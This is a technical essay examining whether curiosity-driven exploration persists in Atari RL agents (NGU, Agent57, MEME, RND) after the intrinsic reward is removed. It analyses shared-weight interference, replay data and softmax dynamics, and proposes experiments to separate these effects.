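For *Breakout* and *Beam Rider*, Badia and colleagues suggest that representations learned from the intrinsic signal "still slightly interfere" with arm 0's learning. "Slightly" seems too weak, since arm 0 scores a third less than the baseline on *Breakout* and almost 40 percent less on *Beam Rider*. But sharing a network looks like part of the problem. The single-policy version, which always had the curiosity reward on, scored 864.0 on *Breakout* and 114.6k on *Beam Rider*, at least as much as the baseline, so curiosity alone did not prevent a high score on either game. The shortfall appeared when one network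 had to learn 32 arms and divide its practice among them.

The amount of curiosity in the other arms may also matter. Apart from the scores for arm 31, all the published NGU results with 32 arms come from arm 0. When Badia and colleagues raised the largest weight in the family from 0.2 to 0.3 and then to 0.5, arm 0's score on *Pong* fell from 20.3 to 19.6 and then to 16.8, although its own weight stayed at zero. However, using 16 arms instead of 32, with the largest weight still at 0.3, also lowered the score, to 17.2. With three seeds per setting, the trend is weak evidence.

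### Games where the score does not come back

On *Robotank*, *Ice Hockey* and *Surround*, arm 0 scores lower than the curious arm, arm 31, and both score far below the baseline. On *Double Dunk*, arm 0 does better than arm 31 but recovers only 16 percent of the lost score. Badia and colleagues cite *Surround* and *Ice Hockey* as games where the exploratory and score-driven policies may be too different for one network to represent both.

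These results are the largest negative leftovers in the table, but they are poor evidence that arm 0 is still curious. On *Surround*, random play scores -10.0 and arm 0 scores -9.6, which is about what a policy that had failed to learn the game would get. The failures themselves look reliable, since the Agent57 paper lists NGU's scores again with slightly different values: 11.6 for *Robotank*, -3.2 for *Ice Hockey*, -9.3 for *Surround* and -12.6 for *Double Dunk*.

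The games in this group also have low scores, even when played well. Across the 57 games, arm 0 falls below the never-curious baseline in all 12 where the baseline scores between 0 and 1,000, and in 24 of the 43 where it scores more than 1,000. A novelty reward of a given size is larger relative to the game reward when points are few. Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the right β depends on the scale of the game's rewards, but they used one set of weights for every game.

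### Games where arm 0 gains from exploration

In *Pitfall!* an agent has to cross many rooms before it earns any reward, and R2D2 never scores above zero. NGU explored an average of 46 rooms per episode and crossed 14 before the first reward. Arm 0 scored 7.8k, against 1.3k for arm 31. Badia and colleagues interpret this as arm 0 optimizing for the score while using what the exploratory arms had learned.

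The benefit depended on the number of arms in the family. On *Pitfall!*, arm 0 scored -1.6 with two arms, -1.9 with eight, 5.0k with 16 and 8.4k with 32 (the 32-arm score differs slightly between the paper's tables). Adding one curious arm was therefore not enough for the score-driven arm to learn the skill, at least in this game.

The single-policy version of NGU scored 9.4k on *Pitfall!*, about seven times the 1.3k scored by arm 31, the curious arm. Badia and colleagues suggest that a single policy is simpler to learn here because exploring and scoring require very similar behaviour. If so, arm 31's low score cannot be attributed simply to curiosity. The "on" score comes from one arm of a shared network, and an agent that was always curious might score much higher or lower.

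The gain is larger on *Private Eye*, where the scores are 100.0k with curiosity off, 65.6k with it on and 31.5k for the never-curious agent. But Badia and colleagues warn that, minor rewards aside, only two remain after a score of 40k, each worth around 30k. The gap between off and on is thus roughly one reward, and the gap between off and never-curious is roughly two.

The size of this gain also depends on NGU's settings. When Badia and colleagues changed the number of arms, the largest weight or the mix of training data, or removed the lifelong part of the novelty reward, arm 0 scored between 38.5k and 58.8k on *Private Eye*. These scores all beat the baseline but are well below 100.0k. They chose the final settings by searching for the combination that beat the human benchmark on the most games in a set of eight, including *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*.

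### The reversal on Montezuma's Revenge

Badia and colleagues discuss *Montezuma's Revenge* more than any other exception. Arm 0 scores 10.4k, well above the baseline's 2.3k, but arm 31 scores 16.8k. In this game, curiosity seems to help the agent during play as well as during training.

The paper's explanation is based on the game's keys and doors. Each level has four keys and six doors, and opening a door earns 300 points and uses up a key. To finish the level, the agent must open two doors just before the final room, so it has to carry two keys past doors it could open for immediate points. Scores above 16k require reaching the second level. An agent that acts almost greedily struggles to save the keys because the reward for doing so comes much later.

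At arm 0's discount factor of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5 percent of its value. If the second level were that far off, it would have to bring in about 6,000 points to outweigh one 300-point door now. Arm 31 discounts later rewards even more heavily, but it earns novelty reward along the way, so continuing can be worthwhile before it scores any points. The difference in discount factor should favour arm 0 here, so it is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

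Curiosity during play might therefore help arm 0 do something useful that it has not learned to do without curiosity. However, the evidence for the reversal is weak.

### What three seeds can establish

Badia and colleagues do not define the ± in their table. It could be the standard deviation across seeds or the standard error of the average, which would be smaller by a factor of √3. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the ranges 10.4k ± 1.5k and 16.8k ± 6.8k overlap. The 6.4k difference has a standard error of about 4.0k if the ± is a standard deviation, or about 7.0k if it is a standard error. With three seeds, both are too large to rule out chance.

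The Agent57 paper adds to the doubt by listing NGU's score on *Montezuma's Revenge* as 19.1k ± 12.6k. If this is arm 0's score, like NGU's other headline results, it is higher than arm 31's 16.8k in the original table, and the reversal disappears.

The error ranges also overlap on *Frostbite*, where arm 0 scores 206.4k ± 150.0k and arm 31 scores 67.9k ± 45.6k. The effect of the switch is therefore unclear there, even though arm 0's average is three times as high. The ranges overlap in five of the 11 games where arm 31 outscored arm 0. On *Boxing*, *Pong*, *Robotank* and *Ice Hockey*, however, the gaps are several times larger than the error bars.

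Since both settings use the same three trained networks, a tester could learn more from the data by subtracting one score from the other for each seed. A training run that went badly might lower both scores, and the subtraction would remove that shared effect. The table gives only the average for each setting, so a reader cannot calculate the difference for each seed.

The two scores for a game may also come from different weights. The Agent57 paper reports the highest average score reached at any time during training, and says the NGU paper did the same. If the on-and-off table was computed this way, arm 0 and arm 31 may have reached their best scores at very different points in training. A stricter test would freeze one copy of the network and run both arms on it.

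### Why equal scores do not prove equal behaviour

An agent can earn the same score whether it takes a direct route or makes long detours through parts of the game that give no points. If it has time to spare before the 30-minute episode limit, the detours may not lower its score. The equal scores on *Q\*bert* could therefore come from quite different play. Only a measure of behaviour, such as the places visited, could show whether the play differed.

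A high score does not show that the agent was trying to score. The version of NGU that Badia and colleagues trained with no game reward scored 383.0 on *Breakout*, almost the same as arm 31's 387.6. They attribute this to the exploratory policy learning to survive, which eventually brings a high score in *Breakout*.

Conversely, behaviour can change a great deal without any change in the weights or β. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Badia and colleagues gave a single-policy NGU a hand-made description of the state, including the number of keys held, and cleared its novelty memory after every third episode instead of after each one. The trained agent scored 14,660 in the first episode after clearing and 34,040 in the third, and it used a different combination of keys and doors each time. Because the contents of the memory affected how the agent played, a tester comparing curiosity on and off should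 start both runs with the same contents in the novelty memory.

### Why Agent57's published scores are not a switched-off test

Agent57 beats the human benchmark on all 57 games, including those where NGU failed. It scores 9.5 on *Surround* and 127.3 on *Robotank*, close to the never-curious baseline. These published scores do not come from a fixed arm, so they do not show that Agent57 has no leftover on these games.

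The meta-controller is a bandit algorithm, which balances trying out options, called arms, against repeating the ones that have scored best. According to Badia and colleagues, the evaluator switches between two modes every five episodes. In the first, it tries out arms and records the undiscounted game score each one earns. In the second, it plays the arm with the best recent average, and the scores from these five episodes go into the results.

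The bandit can select an arm with curiosity on. On *Hero*, it generally selected arms with a high β and a low discount factor throughout training, so Agent57's score of 114.7k on that game was probably achieved with curiosity on. On *Gravitar*, *Crazy Climber*, *Beam Rider* and *James Bond*, it shifted during training from exploratory arms towards score-driven ones with longer horizons.

Choosing the best arm makes sense for getting high scores, but it can hide a failure of arm 0. A tester who applied the same rule to the two NGU arms in the table would report arm 0's 99.7 on *Boxing*, but on *Robotank* would report arm 31's 24.9 and leave out arm 0's 9.1. To measure a leftover in Agent57, a tester would have to fix arm 0 and report its score even where another arm does better.

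### MEME, a later agent in the same line

MEME, the successor to Agent57 introduced in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, passes the human benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames. It has 16 arms, and its evaluators also play whichever arm the bandit currently rates best. As with Agent57, the headline scores therefore don't show whether curiosity was on or off.

A tester could still fix arm 0 in MEME, and the comparison with a never-curious agent would be fairer in one respect, because arm 0 no longer learns only from its own small share of the play. Every arm learns from every stored sequence. Half of the training signal goes to the arm that played the sequence, and the other half is spread evenly over all 16 arms.

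The effect of removing the intrinsic value head would be harder to interpret in MEME than in Agent57. MEME still has separate extrinsic and intrinsic value heads, but it trains them on the error in their weighted sum. Suppose an action is worth 10 in task reward and 2 in weighted novelty. Heads that estimate 7 and 5 give the correct total of 12, so training has no error to correct. Removing the intrinsic head would then leave an estimate of 7 instead of 10. The MEME paper acknowledges that the split "no longer carries a strict semantic meaning". A version with a single value head performed about as well, which suggests that MEME can score highly without the separation.

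MEME also has a separate policy output, trained to copy the greedy choices of the value heads, and the agent acts on that output. Deleting the intrinsic value head from the trained agent would therefore not change its actions until the policy output was trained on the altered values.

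## Finding where a leftover comes from

Arm 0's reward contains no novelty term, so curiosity can affect it only indirectly, through four possible routes. Arm 0 shares network weights with arms that earn a novelty reward. It may learn from episodes that those arms played. Its network receives the latest intrinsic reward as an input. The network's recurrent memory also carries earlier values of that input through the episode.

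A tester can study a finished agent's input and memory by changing what the network receives, but must train new agents to separate the effects of weights and data.

### Shared weights in the random coin room

The clearest evidence on shared weights comes from "random coin", the empty 15 × 15 room in which taking the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent and the coin start in random positions, the agent moves in four directions, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. In the Agent57 paper, Badia and colleagues trained two versions of NGU there, one with the usual single network and one with separate extrinsic and intrinsic networks, using different values of the largest intrinsic weight β. After 150 million frames, they measured the task return of arm 0 and of the most curious arm.

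An agent that had learned both policies perfectly would score 1 with arm 0, which should walk straight to the coin, and 0 with the most curious arm, which should avoid the coin. With a single network, arm 0 did worse as β grew, even though its own curiosity weight was always zero. With separate networks, it worked over a much wider range of β.

Badia and colleagues attribute the failure to one network having to represent very different values. For a rough calculation, suppose each new square gives one unit of intrinsic reward and β is 0.3. At γ = 0.99, a curious arm that reaches a new square on each of 200 steps has a starting value of about 26, whereas arm 0's value never exceeds 1. At γ = 0.997, stepping towards the coin instead of away from it changes arm 0's value by only about 0.006. Because both arms' estimates come from the same weights, an error too small to matter for the curious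 arm can reverse arm 0's choice. NGU's compression of values would reduce the ratio of 26 to 1, but still leave it at about 10 to 1.

Ending the episode when the coin is collected matters because it forces the two arms to behave differently. If play continued, both arms could collect the coin as quickly as possible, and the curious arm could then explore the rest of the room. Badia and colleagues say that the effect would not occur in that case, but it might be more accurate to say that it would not be visible. The two arms' values would still differ greatly in scale, but a network that confused the arms would collect the coin anyway. A test for interference therefore needs a task in which the curious policy and the task policy cannot both succeed.

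### Separate networks on Atari

*Surround* offers a similar choice. The player can trap the opponent's snake, which earns a point and restarts the board, or keep wandering and see new positions. The Agent57 paper gives scores for NGU with each of its two main changes made alone:

| Version | Score on *Surround* |
| --- | --- |
| Random play | -10.00 |
| NGU | -9.32 |
| NGU with the bandit only | -7.57 |
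| NGU with separate networks only | 9.77 |
| R2D2 (Retrace), never curious | 9.96 |

The bandit can choose any arm for evaluation, so it would probably have found one that played well if one existed. Its low score suggests that none of them had learned the game. With separate networks, the agent scored almost as well as the never-curious baseline, even without the bandit.

Why they helped is less clear. The main text of the Agent57 paper describes the curious policy as wandering to avoid a restart, while the appendix offers the conjecture that it loses points on purpose because a restart brings fresh observations. The appendix also reports that Agent57's exploratory and score-driven policies both beat the human benchmark on *Surround*. If so, the two policies are less opposed than in the coin room, and NGU failed to learn two policies that can both play well. *Ice Hockey* is more like the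 coin room, because in the videos the exploratory policy moves around the rink looking for new configurations and does not try to score goals.

For three other games where NGU's arm 0 did badly, the only comparison is with the complete Agent57:

| Game | NGU | Agent57 | Never-curious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ice Hockey | -3.15 | 63.64 | 86.56 |
| Robotank | 11.62 | 127.32 | 143.59 |
| Double Dunk | -12.63 | 23.93 | 24.0 |

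These gains are large, but they cannot all be credited to separate networks, because Agent57 also added the bandit and higher discount factors, learned from sequences twice as long, and trained for longer than NGU's 35 billion frames. On *Ice Hockey*, Agent57 still scores 23 points below the baseline. Its evaluator plays the arm with the best recent scores, so arm 0 alone is unlikely to have done better.

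Badia and colleagues also removed the separate networks from Agent57 and report a drop of more than 20 percent in performance on ten difficult games. They use the capped human-normalised score, which counts random play as 0 and anything at or above the human benchmark as 100 percent. Capping the published average for each game for NGU with only the bandit gives a slightly smaller drop of 18.5 points, though capping each run before averaging would make the drop larger. *Surround* alone accounts for 8.5 of those points, and *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye* account for most of the rest. Six of the ten games stay at 100 percent. Interference is therefore severe in a few games, but this measure does not detect it in most of them.

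### Two arms are enough

Arm 0 might do worse than the baseline because it gets less practice. NGU's results with smaller families suggest this is not the main reason, at least on *Breakout* and *Beam Rider*, where Badia and colleagues suspected slight interference.

| Agent | Breakout | Beam Rider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never-curious | 838.3 | 111.1k |
| NGU, 2 arms | 576.0 | 71.8k |
| NGU, 8 arms | 524.1 | 64.0k |
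| NGU, 16 arms | 549.0 | 73.9k |
| NGU, 32 arms | 532.8 | 68.7k |

If the arms share the frames equally, arm 0 plays half of them in a family of two and one thirty-second in a family of 32. Its score changes little between the two, even though it gets one-sixteenth as much practice in the larger family. Most of the drop in its score already appears when it shares its network with one curious arm.

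A tester would isolate the effect of sharing by giving arm 0 its own network and training it on the same stored episodes with the same inputs. If the leftover disappears, shared weights caused it. The NGU paper suggests a similar remedy, in which the arms do not share representations. Agent57 instead uses separate networks for extrinsic and intrinsic reward. Its arms still share the extrinsic network, so its results do not show how much arm 0 loses by that sharing.

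### Measuring interference during training

More recent work describes the same difficulty in other settings. *Momba* (2026) studies agents that use a single policy for many trade-offs between objectives. It notes that the policy generalises less well when the trade-offs call for very different behaviour, although sharing should in theory speed up learning, and proposes newer network architectures as a remedy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related conflict in networks that estimate values and choose actions from shared layers. If the value loss dominates, those layers may become good for predicting rewards but poor for improving the policy.

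Arms can also dominate one another in this way. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* warns that arms with large values may dominate learning and destabilise arms with small ones, particularly where the game's own rewards are very small. Its agent, MEME, therefore divides each arm's errors by their typical size before training on them. The warning fits NGU's poor results in low-scoring games, although it concerns differences in discount factor as well as in novelty reward.

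*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) concerns the training of language models, but a tester could adapt its definition of interference. Interference occurs when an objective falls from its peak by more than both the noise level and 15 percent of its observed range, while at least one other objective improves after that peak. In one experiment, a model's accuracy on mathematics problems peaked within 200 steps under almost every training method, then fell by 0.10 to 0.16 while training continued on several objectives.

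This definition, applied to arm 0's score over training, would catch a skill that the agent learned and then lost, but it would miss *Surround*, where NGU hardly learned to play. A second measure in the same paper avoids this problem. It is the cosine of the angle between the weight changes that two objectives would produce. A value of 1 means both objectives push the shared weights in the same direction, and a negative value means they conflict. A tester could compute this cosine for arm 0 and arm 31 throughout training. Conflict would make interference more plausible, but only the experiment with a separate network would show that interference caused the low score.

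### Why interference is not a habit

A low score from arm 0 can come from interference, which is a network's failure to represent two policies, even if the agent no longer values exploration. This interference is not a habit, which is behaviour that continues after the agent has stopped valuing the outcome that trained it, because arm 0 never earned a novelty reward.

On *Robotank*, arm 0 scored well below both arm 31 and the never-curious baseline. This looks more like damage than a surviving preference, because if arm 0 had kept the curious policy, it should play roughly as arm 31 does.

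Interference can still produce behaviour that resembles curiosity. A network that has not learned to distinguish the arms may give arm 0 some of the values of arm 31, the curious arm, and arm 0 would then avoid the coin for the same reason. The task return would be 0 whether arm 0 had these values or incoherent ones.

A test in the coin room could show whether arm 0's estimates are merely noisy or borrowed from the curious arm. The tester would place arm 0 next to the coin many times, in different parts of the room. If its estimates are merely noisy, it should take the coin in about a quarter of the trials, since one of its four moves leads there. If they are borrowed, it should almost never take the coin. The tester can also compare the estimates with the correct values, because the value of a move that leaves the agent d steps from the coin is γ to the power d. Errors that favour unvisited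 squares would suggest borrowed values, and errors without that pattern would suggest noise.

Even borrowed values would be a fault of the shared network, so separating the networks should reduce them. If the leftover behaviour were a true habit, there would be no reason to expect separation to reduce it.

### Data gathered by curious arms

Arms with a curiosity reward visit places that an agent trained only on score might never reach. If arm 0 trains on their episodes, it can learn where the rewards are without having to find them itself. This would change what arm 0 learns about the game but not the goal it is trained on, as long as its updates use only the extrinsic reward.

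That condition is worth checking because NGU's replay buffer stores the combined reward, along with the intrinsic reward and the weight of the arm that played. Before arm 0 can learn from another arm's episode, the program has to subtract the weighted intrinsic reward. If it doesn't, arm 0 trains directly on novelty, and the leftover results from a programming error. Agent57's buffer stores the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards separately.

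The table gives arm 0's scores when none of its training data comes from other arms, which is NGU's default, and when half of it does:

| Game | Share 0 | Share 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 10.4k ± 1.6k | 12.0k ± 0.8k |
| Pitfall! | 8.4k ± 4.5k | 5.1k ± 2.4k |
| Private Eye | 100.0k ± 0.4k | 58.8k ± 16.9k |

These results only modestly support Badia and colleagues' conclusion that shared weights matter more than shared data. The ranges overlap on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, and the sharing version scores higher on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The gap on *Private Eye* is large, but it is only slightly more than one of that game's rare 30k rewards.

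The comparison also doesn't remove the influence of curious data. Even at a share of 0, arm 31 trains on its own exploratory episodes, which changes weights that arm 0 also uses. The experiment therefore measures what arm 0 gains by training on those episodes directly, on top of their effect through the shared weights.

NGU's learning method, Retrace, may have limited that gain. A curious arm's episode may depart from arm 0's choices early on, and Retrace ignores what follows. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports that Retrace cuts sequences too aggressively and replaces it with a more tolerant method. The paper's agent, MEME, trains every arm on data from all the arms, which the paper reports works well. MEME differs from NGU in other ways, but this result makes it harder to conclude that shared data matters little in general.

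Separating weights from data takes four agents:

| Arm 0's network | Arm 0 trains on its own episodes | Arm 0 also trains on curious episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared with curious arms | NGU, share 0 | NGU, share 0.5 |
| Its own | Never-curious agent with equal practice | Task policy with curious data |

The agent in the bottom right tests the effect of the data alone. Its weights were never trained with the intrinsic reward, so if it explores more than the agent in the bottom left, the data must be the cause. For a clean test, neither agent in the bottom row should receive the intrinsic reward as an input.

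Two published designs come close to this arrangement. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a task policy and an exploration policy from the same replay buffer, and runs the task policy at test time. Its exploration policy learns from only the novelty bonus. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, the exploration policy learns from the sum of the task and curiosity rewards, so its data should contain more episodes that score well on the task. A tester could use either design if the two policies share no weights.

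Replay can also hurt arm 0 by giving it less training. NGU and Agent57 sample sequences with large prediction errors more often. If the curious arms have larger values and therefore larger errors, the agent may replay their sequences more often than arm 0's. MEME corrects for scale in this sampling as well as in the training loss. In other agents, the tester should count the training sequences arm 0 receives, because its share of the frames played may be misleading.

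### The intrinsic reward as an input

Arm 0 may use the intrinsic-reward input as a clue to where the task reward is, and so appear to seek novelty when it is pursuing only the task reward.

NGU's experiment with a hand-made state description suggests how strongly the intrinsic-reward input can affect behaviour. The agent, a single curious policy, scored more than twice as much in the third episode after its novelty memory was cleared as in the first. The network cannot read the novelty memory directly, and its recurrent state covers only the current episode. Apart from any weight changes between episodes, earlier episodes can therefore affect its choices only through the intrinsic-reward input. Because this agent was trained to maximise novelty, it is unknown whether arm 0 uses the input as much.

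A tester can check this by running arm 0 with its novelty input replaced by values recorded in a different episode. These have a realistic range but no connection with what the agent has just seen. Setting the input to zero is a poor choice because NGU's intrinsic reward stays above roughly 0.3 in normal play. The network therefore receives a zero only at the start of an episode, and may behave oddly just because the value is unfamiliar.

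If arm 0 makes fewer detours with the false signal, its exploration depended on the real one. If its score also falls, the signal was probably helping it with the task. A second test would hold the signal at a value typical of new places, then at one typical of familiar places. An agent that uses the signal to decide when to move on should leave rooms sooner when it is set to the familiar value.

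These tests work only if the novelty system keeps running after the tester switches off the reward, because arm 0 depends on its output. The title of *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) describes a similar dependence in another class of agents.

### The recurrent memory

An agent can retain earlier values of the novelty signal after the signal is replaced halfway through an episode. NGU and Agent57 contain an LSTM, a network layer that keeps a summary of earlier inputs and updates it at every step. That summary can include novelty values from many steps ago. It can also include the rooms the agent has seen, which would let the agent recognise a familiar place without any novelty signal.

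In both agents, the arm number is an input to this memory, so two arms can form different internal states from the same screens. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* treats this as a complication for shared data, because a stored sequence comes with the internal state of the arm that played it, and another arm has to learn from that starting point. MEME no longer feeds the arm number to the LSTM, and the paper reports that this makes the internal states differ less across arms. This shows that the memory can depend on the arm, but not that this dependence causes arm 0 to explore.

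To isolate the effect of the memory, a tester could let arm 31 play for a few hundred steps, save the game and hand control to arm 0. One run would keep arm 31's internal state. The other would use a new state, built by feeding the same screens, actions and game rewards through the network with arm 0's number and a false novelty signal. Both runs would continue from the saved game with the same weights and current inputs, so any consistent difference in behaviour would come from the memory.

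This changes both the arm number and the history of novelty values. A third run, with arm 0's number and the real novelty values, would separate their effects. If the third run explores more than the run with false values, the memory is carrying the novelty signal forward. If all three runs explore equally, the leftover exploration may come from the weights or from the memory of the places themselves.

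### What separate networks leave joined

Agent57 estimates intrinsic and extrinsic values with separate networks. Arm 0 multiplies the intrinsic values by zero, so they don't affect its choices. But arm 0 shares the extrinsic network with the curious arms, and that network learns their task values under curious behaviour.

In the coin room, separating the networks removes the difference in scale. All the extrinsic network's values now lie between 0 and 1, which may explain why arm 0 became so much more robust. But the network still has to learn different patterns for different arms. For arm 0, the correct extrinsic value falls gradually with distance from the coin. For a fully curious arm, it is 1 for a move onto the coin and 0 for every other move. The network has to represent both patterns and use the arm number to select between them, so some interference could remain.

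The two networks also share their replayed sequences and novelty input. Each has its own recurrent memory, so deleting the intrinsic network leaves the other network's memory, which has received the same novelty values.

These remaining connections may also explain why arm 0 can still benefit from exploration. On *Pitfall!*, NGU scored 15.3k in the Agent57 paper's runs and 15.2k with separate networks, while the never-curious baseline scored -0.45. The gain remained even though the extrinsic network shared no weights with the intrinsic one. It could have come through the extrinsic weights that the arms share, through the curious arms' episodes that trained those weights, or through the novelty input. On *Private Eye*, the score fell from 100.3k to 64.0k with separate networks, but the second figure has an error range of 26.3k, so it is unclear whether the separation caused the drop.

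A designer could go further and give arm 0 its own extrinsic network, its own data and no novelty input. That would block all four routes, but arm 0 would then be a never-curious agent that could not benefit from the other arms' exploration.

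## When the policy is a network of its own

Actor-critic agents keep the policy in its own network, called the actor, whereas NGU and Agent57 choose actions from the critic's estimates. The actor takes in the current observation and gives each action a probability. The critic helps train the actor but isn't used to choose actions.

The RND agent of Burda and colleagues is an actor-critic agent with two value heads, one for the game score and one for novelty. A round of training goes as follows:

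1. The actor plays 128 steps in each of 128 copies of the game, and the agent records both rewards at every step.
2. The agent divides the intrinsic rewards by a running estimate of how much their returns vary, which keeps them on a similar scale across games.
3. For each reward, the agent computes an advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the value head predicted. In its simplest form, this is A = r + γV(next state) − V(current state).
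4. The agent weights the two advantages and adds them: A = 2A_E + A_I.
5. A training method called PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) makes actions with a positive total more likely and actions with a negative total less likely.

The agent keeps the two rewards separate until it adds their advantages together. The extrinsic advantage counts double in this sum, so an extrinsic advantage of 0.5 alone gives the same total as an intrinsic advantage of 1 alone. Either one changes the actor's weights in the same way, so those weights contain no separate novelty term that a tester could remove later.

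Deleting the intrinsic value head from a trained RND agent changes none of its actions, as in MEME. Setting the intrinsic weight to zero also has no effect unless training continues. The actor takes only recent screens as input, so there is no novelty signal to cut off.

Burda and colleagues found that once their agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it often went on interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull and climbed on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such states may stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. They report no run with the bonus removed, but removing it without changing the actor's weights would leave this behaviour unchanged.

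### Why a preference can outlast its reward

A choice between two actions shows what further training would do. The actor gives each action a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With two actions, only the difference d between the logits matters:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Let p be the probability of taking a detour instead of the direct route, and let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for the two choices. The expected reward is J = p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂. The slope of p with respect to d is p(1 − p), so the gradient that trains the actor is

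dJ/dd = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

Suppose a novelty bonus on the detour has raised p to 0.9, and the tester then removes the bonus. If both routes give the same task reward, the gradient is zero, so p stays at 0.9 however long training continues.

If the detour reduces task reward, training does correct the policy, but slowly, because the agent seldom tries the direct route. When the probability p of taking the detour is 0.9, the correction is the lost reward multiplied by 0.09. At p = 0.99, the multiplier is only 0.0099. With an exact critic, the one attempt in ten that takes the direct route supplies 90 percent of the correction at p = 0.9, rising to 99 percent from one attempt in a hundred at p = 0.99.

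For small steps, the number of updates needed to bring p back to 0.5 is about

(2d + e^d − e^(−d)) / (step size × cost)

where d is the logit difference at the moment the bonus ends. With a step size of 0.1 and a detour that costs 1 point, this gives:

| Probability of the detour when the bonus ends | Size of the first correction | Updates to return to 0.5, about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 133 |
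| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 1,080 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 10,100 |

An agent that acted greedily on accurate action values would switch to the direct route as soon as that route had the higher value, however small the difference.

Exact ties may be uncommon in games because a detour usually takes time, but the loss in reward can be tiny. RND discounts game rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a detour that delays a reward of 1 by ten steps lowers its discounted value by only about 0.01. The drop from 0.9 back to 0.5 then takes about 13,300 updates instead of 133.

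A real network will not follow these figures exactly. RND trains with Adam, which rescales each weight's updates according to the recent size of its gradients and can therefore speed up a weak correction. The actor also uses the same weights in many situations, so training in one room may shift p in another, even if the task reward there is tied.

### What an entropy bonus changes

Many actor-critic agents also earn a small bonus for keeping their choices random. This bonus is a coefficient τ times the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. In the two-action example, it changes the gradient to

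p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂ − τd)

When the task rewards are equal, the gradient is now zero only at d = 0, or p = 0.5, so the entropy bonus eventually removes the leftover preference. But RND sets τ to 0.001, which makes the correction at p = 0.9 about 0.0002, roughly 450 times weaker than the correction from a 1-point penalty. With a step size of 0.1, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.6 takes about 96,000 updates.

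A larger coefficient works faster but makes the agent's final behaviour more random. With τ = 0.5 and a detour that costs 1 point, training settles at d = −2, where the agent still takes the detour 12 percent of the time. An agent that was never curious would do this too if it had the same entropy bonus, so a tester should train the baseline with the same coefficient.

The results also depend on how the tester picks actions. If a policy gives a detour a probability of 0.6, the agent takes it in about six trials out of ten when it samples its actions, but in every trial when it always takes the most likely action. In the second case, the entropy bonus appears to have had no effect. Recording the action probabilities avoids this problem.

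### Letting the bonus decay

The simplest remedy is to reduce the intrinsic weight gradually during training, so that the last part of training depends mostly on the task reward. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, tested a linear decay of the RND bonus on 61 Atari games, with at least five random seeds per game. Most runs lasted about 49 million frames. The table compares the decaying bonus with a constant one and with no bonus at all:

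| Game | Never-curious | Constant bonus | Decaying bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enduro | 1,025 | 815 | 1,096 |
| Elevator Action | 45,704 | 12,121 | 19,251 |
| Battle Zone | 83,826 | 72,117 | 61,939 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,349 | 1,452 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,500 | 2,217 |

On *Enduro*, decay recovers everything that the constant bonus lost. On *Venture* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, it keeps nearly all of the benefit of exploring, or slightly more. On *Elevator Action*, it recovers only about a fifth of the loss, and on *Battle Zone* it does worse than the constant bonus. The shortfall on *Elevator Action* could be due to a policy that had become too sure of its exploratory choices or to too little practice on the task reward alone, and these explanations cannot be distinguished from game scores.

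The timing of the decay is hard to get right. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, by Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, varied how fast a count-based bonus of 1/√N fades by changing how much each visit adds to N. If N starts at zero, the bonus after 100 visits is 0.1 when each visit adds 1, and 1 when each visit adds 0.01. The bonus disrupted training when it faded slowly and had too little effect on exploration when it faded fast. In the softmax example, a bonus that lasts longer also pushes p closer to 1, which slows the later correction.

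An agent could instead earn a bonus that fades as it runs out of things to learn. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the best one. They study bonuses based on information gain, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works, and prove that these bonuses converge to zero as the agent becomes certain. The proof does not cover what the actor does afterwards, and where task rewards are tied, the actor can keep a preference that the bonus created.

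### Further training on the task reward alone

A tester can also remove the bonus abruptly and keep training. In an RND agent, this means setting the weight on the intrinsic advantage to zero, so that only the extrinsic advantage, A_E, trains the actor.

Separate value heads help when training continues without the bonus, even though deleting one from the finished agent does not change its behaviour. Suppose a detour leads to a state with task value 0 and novelty value 2, while the direct route leads to a state with task value 1 and novelty value 0. A critic with a single head would have learned only the totals, 2 and 1. After the tester removed the bonus, these totals would keep reinforcing the detour until the critic learned new values. With two heads, the agent can immediately use the task values, 0 and 1. These values still describe the curious policy at first, but training updates them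 as the actor changes.

To measure what task-only training removes, a tester could copy the trained agent and train one copy with the bonus and the other without it, for the same number of frames. An agent trained without the bonus from the start, for the same total number of frames, would be the baseline. At regular intervals, the tester would record how many rooms each agent visits and the probabilities it assigns to actions in a fixed set of saved game positions. If exploration declines quickly where it lowers the score and persists where it barely lowers it, the slow softmax correction is a likely explanation.

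Task-only training depends on the agent finding task rewards. In Burda and colleagues' experiments, neither the RND agent nor the never-curious agent found any positive reward in *Pitfall!*. In such a game, further training on the score alone would barely correct the actor, so its exploratory behaviour could persist.

### A separate policy for the task

Schäfer and colleagues' Decoupled RL trains a second policy on the curious policy's data using only the task reward, which avoids retraining the curious policy. In the softmax example, if the task rewards were tied, the second policy's training objective would not favour raising p above 0.5.

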